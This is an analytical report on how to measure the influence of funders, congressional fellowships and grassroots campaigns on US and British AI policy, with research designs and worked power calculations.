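Critics say that the safety groups are not independent either. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, a Washington Examiner investigation, Crozier (2026) charges that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's harms. Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic in 2021, but money from an investor is not money from the company. Financial records can settle whether a group takes money from people with a stake in Anthropic, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the group would say something else without that money.

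A grantee can answer that it worried about AI before anyone funded that work, and the funder can point to its own published aims. In October 2026, safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill as too weak, which also counts against a simple version of the charge, at least for any of those advocates funded by the company's allies.

Company money and philanthropic money are getting harder to tell apart. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If some of that money reaches AI policy institutes, researchers will have to decide whether to count it as corporate. It is probably best to record the donor's financial stake in a separate field, so that readers can classify the grants either way.

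### Why a donor list does not show influence

According to the Quincy report, nothing in its data implies causation. The most obvious reason is selection, since donors may fund institutions that already agree with them. Such gifts may still matter, because the institution can hire more people and publish more, so officials hear the same view more often.

Funders sometimes estimate what would have happened without their grants. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains a $103,000 grant for a report on marijuana legalisation. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that some report would have appeared without the money, but predicts that the grant would make it better. It also gives the potential to influence policy as a reason for the grant. Few records include even a funder's guess about its own effect.

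Unrestricted grants, like the ones to GovAI, are even harder to trace to a publication, because the funder did not order a particular paper that could be checked against its wishes. Commissioned reports are easier to trace. CNAS took $250,000 in 2016 for a report on drone export rules, and leaked emails show its chief executive asking the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates whether the proposal was what the ambassador had in mind.

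Unrestricted money can still influence a think tank, since the recipient usually hopes for another grant. The funder's share of the recipient's budget is a useful measure. Losing $3 million would close an institute that spends $4 million a year, but one that spends $100 million could absorb the loss.

Think tanks that hope to have their grants renewed can censor themselves, which leaves almost no record. The Quincy brief draws on a study by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who interviewed staff and grant managers at think tanks working on nuclear weapons. A grant manager told them that recipients know "they might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal". All 45 think tanks in their sample had taken money from nuclear contractors or from governments with an interest in the weapons. The interviews are good evidence that staff feel pressure, but the study had no unfunded think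 tanks for comparison, so it can't show how much the funding changed the published work.

Leaked drafts are better evidence. The Atlantic Council let the same ambassador comment on a draft report about Iran. The author accepted some of the smaller suggested changes but kept the main argument, so the donor had access and a little influence.

### Testing whether gifts change what nonprofits say

*Hall of Mirrors* is the best attempt to get past these problems. It builds on *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2019), which found that corporate foundations give more to charities in a congressional district when its representative joins a committee that matters to the company. The later study examines whether nonprofits support their donors in return when they write to regulators.

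The researchers linked grants from the foundations of large US companies to the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies from 2003 to 2016. Their sample has 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that commented at least once. They began by asking whether a company and a nonprofit are more likely to comment on the same rule after a gift. In simplified form, they estimated

*C* = β*D* + pair effect + year effect

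where *C* is 1 if company and nonprofit comment on the same rule in a given year, and *D* is 1 if the company's foundation gave to the nonprofit in that year or the year before. The pair effect absorbs everything constant about the two organisations. A drug company and a health charity, for example, will always share some interests. That leaves β to measure how the same pair behaves with and without a recent gift, which removes the simplest kind of selection.

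A recent gift raised the chance that a pair commented on the same rule by 0.133 percentage points. Bertrand and colleagues call this a 76 percent increase because the average chance across all pairs was 0.175 percent. That percentage exaggerates the effect, since most of those pairs never exchanged money. The study's simplest model implies that pairs with a recent gift commented on the same rule about 1.3 percent of the time, and relative to that rate, 0.133 points is an increase of roughly a tenth. In the strictest model, gifts made just after the comments had no such association, which makes it less likely that a shared interest explains the result.

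The researchers then compared the comments' content. They used software to turn each comment into a list of numbers summarising its vocabulary, and measured how close the two lists in each pair were. Comments were 4.7 percent of a standard deviation more similar after a recent gift. When the researchers compared each pair only with itself, the estimate was 6.1 percent but only weakly significant. An effect of this size would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd.

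Because comments with similar wording can express different opinions, the researchers also scored how negative each comment was. They found no sign that gifts brought the two sides' scores closer together or pushed them apart. They conclude that the extra similarity doesn't come from nonprofits using the same words to argue the opposite position. But the test gives no evidence that nonprofits changed sides.

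Finally, they looked at the agencies' response. When a recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16 percent of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company a third more often. Controlling for the company's lobbying of the agency did not change these results. But the measure covers only the discussion, not the binding text, and an agency may discuss a comment at length in order to reject it.

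Bertrand and colleagues suggest that nonprofits may sell their comments, or that companies may fund nonprofits that happen to agree with them on the rule in question. The pair effect can't rule out the second explanation, because a company and a nonprofit may agree on one rule but not the next. The researchers argue that even in that case, regulators who don't know about the money would be misled into treating two linked comments as independent.

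Some case studies support the view that funding influences the positions groups take. The Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, took $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light and filed comments copied from the company's lobbying materials. The conference's director later said that the money depended on supporting the utilities' position.

These results may not carry over to think tanks. In a footnote, the researchers report that gifts seemed less likely to prompt comments from research and policy nonprofits than from other nonprofits, although the difference was marginally significant at best.

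### What an AI version would need

An AI study could start from the 2,664 comments that Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered from 40 federal dockets on AI for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, which sorts the commenters into types such as business, university and civil society. A researcher would still have to add dated grants for every nonprofit in the set, and those are missing for the most interesting donors. *Hall of Mirrors* used corporate foundations because they file returns. Researchers could trace a gift from an AI company's own budget, or from an executive's donor-advised fund, only if the nonprofit chose to disclose it.

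The sample of AI comments is also small. The weakly significant estimate of 6.1 percent came from 71,195 pairs of comments. With a tenth as many pairs, the standard error would be about three times as large, and an effect would have to reach about 22 percent of a standard deviation to be significant. An AI study of that size could easily miss a real effect. Many nonprofits will also have commented only once, leaving no earlier comment for comparison.

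The method compares a nonprofit's comment with its donor's, so it doesn't work when the donor is a philanthropic foundation that files no comments. Researchers could use the foundation's published statements on AI policy instead, but these are unlikely to address the details of a rule.

A better design might compare the later comments of institutes that narrowly won a grant with those of institutes that narrowly missed one, using the same logic as the study of share prices after close elections. Researchers could do this if Coefficient Giving or a company released a list of the applicants it narrowly turned down. Any gap between the two groups would be evidence of the grants' effect.

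### Citations as a measure of uptake

A think tank that writes exactly what its donor wants still has no influence if nobody uses its work. The usual measure of use is the number of citations in official documents. Databases such as Overton, which tracks policy documents and their references, make these easy to count. The count misses ideas that officials borrow without credit, and it includes citations that attack the report. A more serious problem is that a committee can cite a report to support a decision it has already made.

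In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks that lean clearly left or right. Only 5 to 6 percent of the papers were cited by both sides. To estimate how much overlap chance alone would produce, they shuffled the party labels while keeping the number of citations per paper and per party fixed, and got 12 to 13 percent.

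The parties also work on different subjects, which could explain some of the gap, so the researchers matched documents with nearly identical titles, but the gap remained. In one pair, on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited work on who gains from an increase, and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited work almost entirely on jobs. Both cited the same paper in just one case out of 62.

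Citations depend heavily on who is looking for support. If Republican committees keep citing a right-leaning institute's AI report, the report may have persuaded them, or they may have cited it to support a position they already held. The study leaves out centrist think tanks, so it can't show how common this is across the field. Its funders included two left-leaning groups, Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, and it finds that left-leaning think tanks cite science far more than right-leaning ones. The data and code are public, so sceptics can rerun the analysis.

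In a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that think-tank documents citing at least some research used by both sides received 36.9 percent more policy citations than comparable documents that did not. They stress that this is a correlation. Overlap between the research each side cited was especially low in computer science, at only 20 to 25 percent of what chance would produce. Computer science is much broader than AI policy, but this result suggests that raw citation counts for AI reports will mostly measure popularity within one camp. A citation from the other party's committee is better evidence of persuasion, because that committee had less reason to look for the report.

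## Fellowships and the movement of staff

Officials mostly learn about think-tank research through their aides. Outside organisations pay some of these aides, who are known in Washington as fellows. Fellows work in a congressional office or federal agency, usually for six months to two years. The office or agency directs their work, while a nonprofit, scientific society or company pays them.

Congressional offices want fellows because technical staff are scarce. Congress had its own advisory body on technology from 1974 until House Republicans closed it in 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, contrasts that loss with the lobbying presence of six of the largest technology companies, which employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, found in October that apparently no aide employed directly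 by a House member worked only on AI. Few specialists come on their own, since fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go into public service, according to Stanford HAI, a university research institute.

### Who pays the fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the best-known AI programme. Its job advert from early 2026, *Senior Program Associate*, lists more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and a further 35 for 2026. The call for 2027, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), offers a base salary of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to a new senior grade. All fellows train part-time for about three months and then approach hosts, with Horizon making introductions. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks.

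Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, set up the fellowship and paid almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Tax returns for 2022 to 2024 show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest amount, $11.8 million or about 39 percent of the total, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Their share may be higher, because millions came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a donor-advised fund. Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs.

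TechCongress is funded mainly by foundations and places technologists only in Congress. Its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* gives a total of 123 fellows so far. Its *Where They're Serving* shows the 15 fellows in the 2026 cohort split evenly among senators' offices, House members' offices and committees.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much older and larger scheme. It began with seven fellows in 1973 and now places more than 250 a year across the federal government, according to STPF Alumni's *Who We Are*. Most work on subjects other than AI. In 2023 AAAS quickly assembled a small AI cohort for the Senate. Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher in the cohort, interviewed on August 15, received an offer on August 18 and flew to Washington on August 30, then advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI (Wagstaff 2026).

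In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, were helping to pay for that cohort of AAAS fellows, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Congress was considering regulating the industry at the time. AAAS has since advertised another AI cohort for Congress, for 2026–27 (Vanderbilt University, *STPF Application Is Now Open*, 2025).

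| Programme | Who pays | Size | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Philanthropic funders, with Good Ventures the largest on record | Over 80 since 2022, plus 35 in 2026 | Congress, agencies, think tanks |
| TechCongress | Mainly foundations | 123 in total, 15 in 2026 | Congress |
| AAAS, all subjects | Mostly federal agencies and scientific societies | Over 250 a year | All three branches |
| AAAS AI cohort, 2023–24 | AAAS, with money from technology companies | 6 | Senate |

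### Rules written for companies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits lend people to federal agencies and keep paying them. Lazzaro (2023) writes in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that the act also permits fellows in Congress, but the House's own guidance relies on House rules, which generally forbid outsiders to pay for official work. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly serve the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. Members should not give fellows duties that directly or indirectly benefit their sponsor. The Senate bars fellows from working on issues tied to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, according to POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*.

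The rules work reasonably well when the sponsor is a company. A fellow paid by Nvidia, for example, could not work on chip exports. The rules are much less clear when the sponsor is a foundation that wants stricter AI policy but would not profit from it. If "benefit" is read broadly, a fellow funded by a cancer charity could not work on cancer research, which seems absurd. If it is read narrowly, any donor may pay for congressional staff who work on the donor's cause, which is roughly what Horizon's critics object to.

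Disclosure of who pays congressional fellows is patchy. A Senate rule requires supervisors to report anyone who works for them for more than four weeks on outside pay (U.S. Senate, *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*). Offices file the report when the fellow starts, every quarter and when the fellow leaves (Senate Ethics Committee, 2021), and it gives the source and rate of pay. Tim Stretton of POGO told a House committee that about 16 percent of 2,014 Senate forms going back to 1988 did not identify who paid the fellow (Stretton, *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*). Among 442 reports from 2016 to 2018, the share was still about 14 percent.

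Unfiled forms are a bigger problem than incomplete ones. POGO checked one programme's list of 87 former fellows, a little under half of whom had served in the Senate. The Senate had no paperwork for 76 percent of those who had served there. The House kept no records on fellows, so POGO could not run the same check there. The House's 2022 manual requires only that a sponsor be willing to state its sponsorship in writing.

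A completed form can also list the wrong payer. Stretton found a fellow who listed AAAS as the source of pay when the money came from IEEE-USA, a professional group for engineers. If the AI fellows of 2023 filled in their forms the same way, a reader would see only AAAS and have no reason to suspect that Microsoft or Google was involved.

### The dispute over Horizon

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's account of the story, the three senators helping majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Politico alleged that the fellows belonged to a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term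 AI risks, which critics feared would distract Congress from rules that would bind technology companies now.

Open Philanthropy listed fellows on its website with their hosts and biographies, so Lazzaro went too far in calling the operation covert, at least when it comes to the placements. But someone who met one of these fellows in a Senate office would not necessarily have known about the list.

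Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions and lets fellows and hosts set the agenda. Its fundraising policy commits it to refusing money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. He also argued that government can't govern AI without independent expertise, and that people who have worked at an AI company don't necessarily support it, since some former employees are quite critical of what they saw there.

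The independence policy has some value, but it addresses orders from donors, and the more plausible concern is who applies. A programme that doesn't screen for ideology, as Horizon says it doesn't, can still recruit a group that leans one way if the people who hear about it and want to join come from the same circles. Horizon's early leaders came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another Open Philanthropy grantee. An unnamed source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. A survey of fellows' opinions before they started would show how wide the range is, but nobody seems to have published one.

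Two years after Politico's story, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon's profiles described one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls" and another as researching them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, and the Senate included it in its annual defence bill.

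These facts show that the fellows had access and that some of them worked on a policy that many of Horizon's backers favour. They don't establish the "secured influence" in the headline. Banks's office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill, and Banks was a hawk on China well before 2025, so a bill putting American chip buyers first is about what one would expect from his office anyway. Congress also left the measure out of the final defence act, so any help the fellow gave with the bill did not result in a law.

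Critics of philanthropic money and critics of corporate money could cite the same Senate offices as examples. In the autumn of 2023 Heinrich and Rounds each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy and, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), one from the AAAS cohort that technology companies helped to fund. That cohort also included a researcher from GovAI, itself an Open Philanthropy grantee. If either senator's position on AI had changed that year, a reporter could have attributed the change to either source of funding.

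### Reading a placement list

Horizon and TechCongress publish lists of where their fellows were placed, which are better evidence than lobbying filings on several points. The lists give each fellow's name, office and dates, and often their training and previous employer. They therefore document access directly. They are also a fair guide to expertise, since anyone can check whether a fellow has worked on machine learning.

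Published lists of fellows give little detail about their work. Nine of the 15 TechCongress fellows in 2026 have AI explicitly in their portfolio. One of the other six is listed as working on "consumer protection with a focus on privacy" for Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author of the House's draft AI preemption bill. That description would fit a fellow who spent the year on privacy alone, or one who also answered AI questions every week because nobody else in the office knew more about AI. The lists also leave out advice that fellows give outside their own office, to one another or to aides they met in training, and Horizon advertises its community of more than 100 fellows and alumni as a benefit of its fellowship.

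Horizon and TechCongress count different jobs when they report on their alumni's careers, so their figures can't be compared. Horizon says that over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, apparently including jobs at think tanks. TechCongress says that 30 of its 123 fellows, or 24 percent, became full-time congressional staff. Neither figure shows what the same people would have done without a fellowship, and a programme that selects people who want a career in public service should expect many of them to have one. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, offers some evidence on this. The fellows interviewed for it all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but satisfied participants are a sample biased in the programme's favour.

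The biggest difficulty in measuring fellows' influence is that offices choose to host them. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in June 2026 and co-sponsored another in July on shutting down dangerous models. In October, Moran announced plans to recruit an AI fellow for the next Congress. If Moran sponsors five AI bills in 2027, someone making a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the fellow an interest in AI that Moran already had.

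### What a connection is worth

Staff also move from government into lobbying, a path usually called the revolving door. Federal law bars senior congressional aides from lobbying their old office for a year, and Stretton asked Congress to apply a similar limit to former fellows. Lobbying filings disclose some former government posts. Economists and political scientists have studied careers like these to estimate what a personal connection is worth, and their research designs are the best available models for studying fellows.

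*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examined what happened to the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress when that member left office. Comparing them with other lobbyists would not have isolated the value of the connection, because former aides may be more capable. When the member leaves, the lobbyist loses the connection but keeps the same skills and knowledge of procedure. Revenue for former Senate aides fell by 24 percent when their senator left, or roughly $180,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been senior or sat on powerful committees. It also appeared in a small set of unexpected departures, which makes it less likely that clients were reacting to something else. For former House aides, the drop was smaller and less certain.

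This is strong evidence that clients pay for access, but it doesn't show whether that access changed any law, and clients may be overpaying.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) used roughly a decade of federal filings to study whether lobbyists sell contacts or knowledge. They treated lobbyists as connected to the politicians to whom the lobbyists gave campaign money, and looked at what happened when those politicians changed committees. If a member moves from a health committee to one that handles defence, a connected lobbyist who sells expertise in health policy should keep filing on health, while one who sells the relationship should start filing on defence. Lobbyists did tend to follow their politicians in this way. The study also found some genuine specialists whom politicians of both parties were willing to hear, but connections brought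 a more consistent financial premium than expertise did.

A version of both tests will be possible for AI in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers, committee chairs change and some members leave. If AI clients mainly buy access, lobbyists tied to departing members should lose AI income, and lobbyists tied to the new chairs should begin listing AI on their filings even if they have not worked on it before. Republicans' loss of the majority will reduce the income of Republican-linked lobbyists generally, so the comparison has to be between lobbyists of the same party.

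Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives*, come closest to the question about fellows, because they looked at what members do. Using staff records for the Congresses from 1997 to 2010, they identified pairs of House members linked by an important aide who had moved between their offices. Linked members were more alike in their voting, and in how effectively they moved bills, than their other characteristics would predict. The researchers controlled for known similarities between members but could not assign aides to offices at random, so the result may partly reflect aides moving between offices that already agreed. The study also concerns senior permanent staff, and a fellow on a one-year placement probably has less influence.

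### A test for AI fellowships

A study of AI fellows could borrow from all this. It would compare host offices before and after their first AI fellow with similar offices that had not yet hosted one. Future hosts make better comparisons than offices that never host, since they too will eventually want a fellow. The estimate is

*δ* = (*H*₁ − *H*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

where *H*₀ and *H*₁ are the average number of AI bills that host offices sponsored in the Congress before the placement and the one during it, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the same averages for the comparison offices. Subtracting the second change removes whatever affected everyone, such as the surge of public concern about AI in 2026.

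The following numbers are illustrative. Host offices go from 0.8 AI bills to 1.6, and comparison offices from 0.5 to 1.0. The hosts' increase is 0.8, of which 0.5 would have happened anyway, so *δ* is 0.3 bills per office. Suppose too that the change in a single office's count has a standard deviation of 1.5, because a few members introduce many bills and most introduce none. With 20 hosts and 60 comparison offices, the standard error is

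1.5 × √(1/20 + 1/60) ≈ 0.39

and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.1 bills. The fellows might have suppressed bills or more than doubled them.

The table gives the smallest effect such a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting, again using illustrative numbers and three comparison offices for each host.

| Host offices | Comparison offices | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
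|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 0.71 | 2.0 bills |
| 20 | 60 | 0.39 | 1.1 bills |
| 40 | 120 | 0.27 | 0.8 bills |
| 260 | 780 | 0.11 | 0.3 bills |

Six of the 2026 TechCongress fellows work on AI in a member's own office, as did five of the six AAAS fellows of 2023. Horizon had placed 15 fellows in Congress by late 2025, some of them on committees. Together, these fellows account for at most 26 members' offices, and fewer without repeats, since Senator Rounds's office appears in both the AAAS and TechCongress groups. Earlier TechCongress cohorts would add some. But detecting an effect of 0.3 bills would take 1,040 offices, and Congress has 535 voting members. At 30 new host offices per Congress, researchers would need about 17 years to collect enough.

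Cosponsorships are more plentiful than bills and would give a steadier count, but adding a name to someone else's bill takes a member very little effort. Hearing questions are a better test of Politico's charge, which was more about emphasis than volume. A researcher could code each AI question as about catastrophic risk or present harms such as discrimination. Suppose every office asks ten AI questions in each period, and the share about catastrophic risk rises from 10 to 25 percent among 20 host offices and from 10 to 20 percent among 60 comparison offices. The estimated effect is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points even if we generously assume that one senator's ten questions are independent of each other.

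Selection is also a problem. Moran's fellow would appear influential under any of these measures, because the office's interest in AI was already rising. It would help to check whether interest among hosts and future hosts followed the same trend in earlier Congresses. It would help more to compare hosts with offices that wanted a particular fellow but lost out to another host. Horizon presumably knows which offices these are, since it says that most fellows receive several offers. Both groups wanted a fellow at the same time, so the comparison would remove much of the difference in interest. Some difference would remain, because fellows who care about AI will tend to choose the office that is busiest with it.

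The design cannot cover committee fellows, because a committee has no equivalent to compare it with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority staff, for example, had a TechCongress fellow working on export controls in both 2025 and 2026, as TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* and the later list show. Irwin notes that technical knowledge in Congress typically passes from committee staff to members' own aides, so committee placements may well matter most.

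A study of 20 offices could still refute the boldest claims about fellows' influence. If fellows routinely got two more AI bills introduced per office, the study would almost certainly detect the effect. It would miss a single fellow who wrote one decisive clause, because one clause in one office barely changes an average.

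## Measuring grassroots campaigns

Lobbyists and fellows deal with lawmakers directly, but a campaign can also go through voters by asking them to email a senator, sign a petition or join a march. *Grassroots lobbying* means urging the public to contact officials in order to affect policy. *Mowing Down the Grassroots* (2015), a report from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, defines it broadly enough to cover both a volunteer's appeal to friends and a corporate advertising campaign.

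*Astroturf* is paid campaigning made to look spontaneous. *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of AI-written social media posts, points out that the opinions in such a campaign need not be false, because the deception is about how many people hold them. That makes astroturf hard to identify. If a retired teacher sees a company's advert, agrees with it and writes to Congress, the letter is sincere even though the company paid to prompt it.

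### What outsiders can see

Because appeals to the public are not lobbying contacts, an organisation can usually spend $10 million telling voters to call their senators without disclosing it under federal lobbying law. In 2007 the Senate considered requiring paid grassroots firms to register, but voted to drop the idea. The Institute for Justice also opposes such rules in the states, arguing that disclosing contributors may scare off people who fear retribution for an unpopular view. That concern is serious for someone who gives $50, but less so for an advocacy group with millions in the bank.

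Investigators can find some spending on grassroots campaigns in public records. A nonprofit's tax return shows its total spending on advertising and names its best-paid contractors, but it can appear almost two years after the money is spent. Google and Meta publish libraries of political adverts much sooner, with rough costs and view counts, but these miss money that a campaign pays influencers directly to post videos as ordinary content. Some states, including California and New York, treat spending on public appeals as lobbying, though only when the appeals concern state decisions.

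The most useful records would be the mail logs of congressional offices, which can show who wrote, from where and about which bill. But the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, and offices rarely release these logs, so outsiders mostly have to trust the message counts that campaigns report.

### Names on a list

Build American AI is a nonprofit offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future. It launched in late 2025 to run adverts promoting federal regulation over state laws and does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). It has advertised a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters.

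Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* checked that claim against the Google and Meta data. By early March 2026, the adverts that collected the sign-ups had drawn 10 to 12 million views and cost between $500,000 and $600,000. If every name on the list came from the adverts, each cost little more than a dollar.

Transformer accepts that many of the people are real but questions how many are committed. It is also unclear what they support. One advert read "Congress must act now", which someone who wants tough safety rules could endorse, but supporters who send the group's template letter ask legislators to clear away unnecessary regulations. The other side's branding needs similar care, since Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech" while Anthropic helps to fund it.

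Petitions have the same weakness, and many also don't account for where the signers live. A petition to the US Senate on Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* page showed 645 names in September 2026, or about 13 per state. The Statement on Superintelligence had over 136,000 signatures, but it was open to people around the world, most of whom have no US senator.

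Few people who add their name to a campaign go on to do anything harder for it. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, compares British campaigns and reports that Greenpeace's Climate Vote campaign collected 223,737 voter pledges but only 10,315 emails to candidates, fewer than one for every 20 pledges.

### Messages sent

ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In its report on its work from December 2024 to January 2026, it counts more than 160,000 messages to US and British lawmakers from more than 30,000 people (ControlAI, 2026). That is about five messages per person, so the number of senders is the better measure of support. ControlAI's US page now lists over 195,000 messages but not the number of senders.

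The effect of the emails seems modest. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement on AI risk, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. lgonza estimates that over 10,000 emails from British subscribers directly produced five to ten of those signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Nearly half the politicians who met ControlAI's staff went on to sign. But politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction risk are probably more receptive than the rest, so the gap exaggerates how much meetings help.

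The assessment discloses a conflict of interest. Its writers belong to a volunteer community that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on the draft. Parliament publishes its debates and amendments, including an amendment on emergency shutdown powers that ControlAI helped to draft, so outsiders can check those parts of the record but not the email count.

A campaign's message total can far exceed the number of messages any one congressional office receives. Suppose a group wants to persuade the chair of a House committee to stop holding up an AI bill. It has 40,000 subscribers nationwide and sends them three alerts, each with a tool that emails the subscriber's representative and both senators. The same 5 percent of subscribers respond every time, which produces 18,000 messages. If subscribers are spread evenly across House districts, the chair's office receives about 14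 of those messages, from about five constituents.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People who respond | 5% of 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Messages the group can announce | 2,000 × 3 officials × 3 alerts | 18,000 |
| Responders in the chair's district, if spread evenly | 2,000 ÷ 435 districts | 4 or 5 |
| Messages the chair gets from constituents | 2,000 ÷ 435 × 3 alerts | about 14 |

The group can truthfully report 18,000 messages to Congress, while the chair has heard from perhaps five people in a district of about 760,000, or possibly from nobody if the subscribers cluster around San Francisco and Boston. ControlAI's own figures are better, but even if all 30,000 senders lived in the United States, they would average 69 per House district over 14 months.

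In a 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, summarised in *Writing Your Representatives*, senior congressional staff said they gave the most weight to in-person visits, followed by individual messages, lobbyists and form letters. Staff have an incentive to say that constituents come before lobbyists, so the first and last places in that ranking are more believable than the middle. Neblo (2025) testified to the House that easy digital contact can make messages seem less authentic to staff, and that offices face rising volumes of messages without good ways to understand what people want.

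### People in the street

Protesting takes more effort than clicking, so turnout is a better sign of commitment. It is also easier for reporters to check. On October 20, 2026, Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded that summer by climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders, organised rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. If 50 sites had each drawn that many, the national total would have been about 1,200.

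A month earlier, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) had also reported about two dozen people. An organiser with Stop the AI Race spoke at the October rally, so some of the same activists probably attended both. Adding up attendance across events counts regular attendees many times.

PauseAI, which wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, drew about 1,000 people to a London march on November 21, its largest by its own account. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) and CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* both give that round number, and both may have taken it from the organisers. Even so, the group's protests have grown, as its first in Britain, in 2023, had two participants, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Foot also reports that tens of thousands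 of people signed up in September 2026. If that means at least 20,000, the November march drew at most one person for every 20 sign-ups.

Protesters who march against AI don't all want the same thing. Two weeks after PauseAI's march, hundreds of people joined one in London organised by the environmental group Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK, partly to oppose the growth of data centers. ControlAI does not support moratoriums on data centers, because they don't address extinction risk. A single count of anti-AI protesters would therefore combine people whose demands no single bill could meet.

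Critics of these protests also portray them as astroturf. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on a conservative blog, Eastman (2026) put the word "protests" in quotation marks. Matching T-shirts show that somebody organised and paid for a protest, which is true of most protests. To show that a protest was astroturf, a critic would need evidence that organisers paid people to attend or hid who was behind it.

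### Polls and publicity

Polls avoid the problem of self-selected supporters, but campaigns choose which questions to quote. *Cheat sheet*, a set of notes for volunteers who meet legislators' staff about AI risk, suggests mentioning a 2025 Gallup finding that 97 percent of Americans agree AI needs rules. That figure is very little evidence of support for any particular bill, since both PauseAI and a company seeking one light national standard could quote it. NBC's 2026 exit poll asked voters how much AI and data centers affected their choice, and a voter angry about electricity bills could give the same answer as one worried about extinction.

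Poll respondents give up nothing by answering. Legislators need to know how many people would change their vote over AI policy, and asking respondents to choose between AI rules and lower taxes or cheaper housing comes closer to measuring this.

Media reach is the easiest number to inflate. ControlAI lists 18 media publications and 14 videos made with creators who have over 20 million subscribers combined. Many people subscribe to several channels and skip most videos, so the audience could be a small fraction of 20 million. View counts would be a better measure, though they can include repeat views by the same person.

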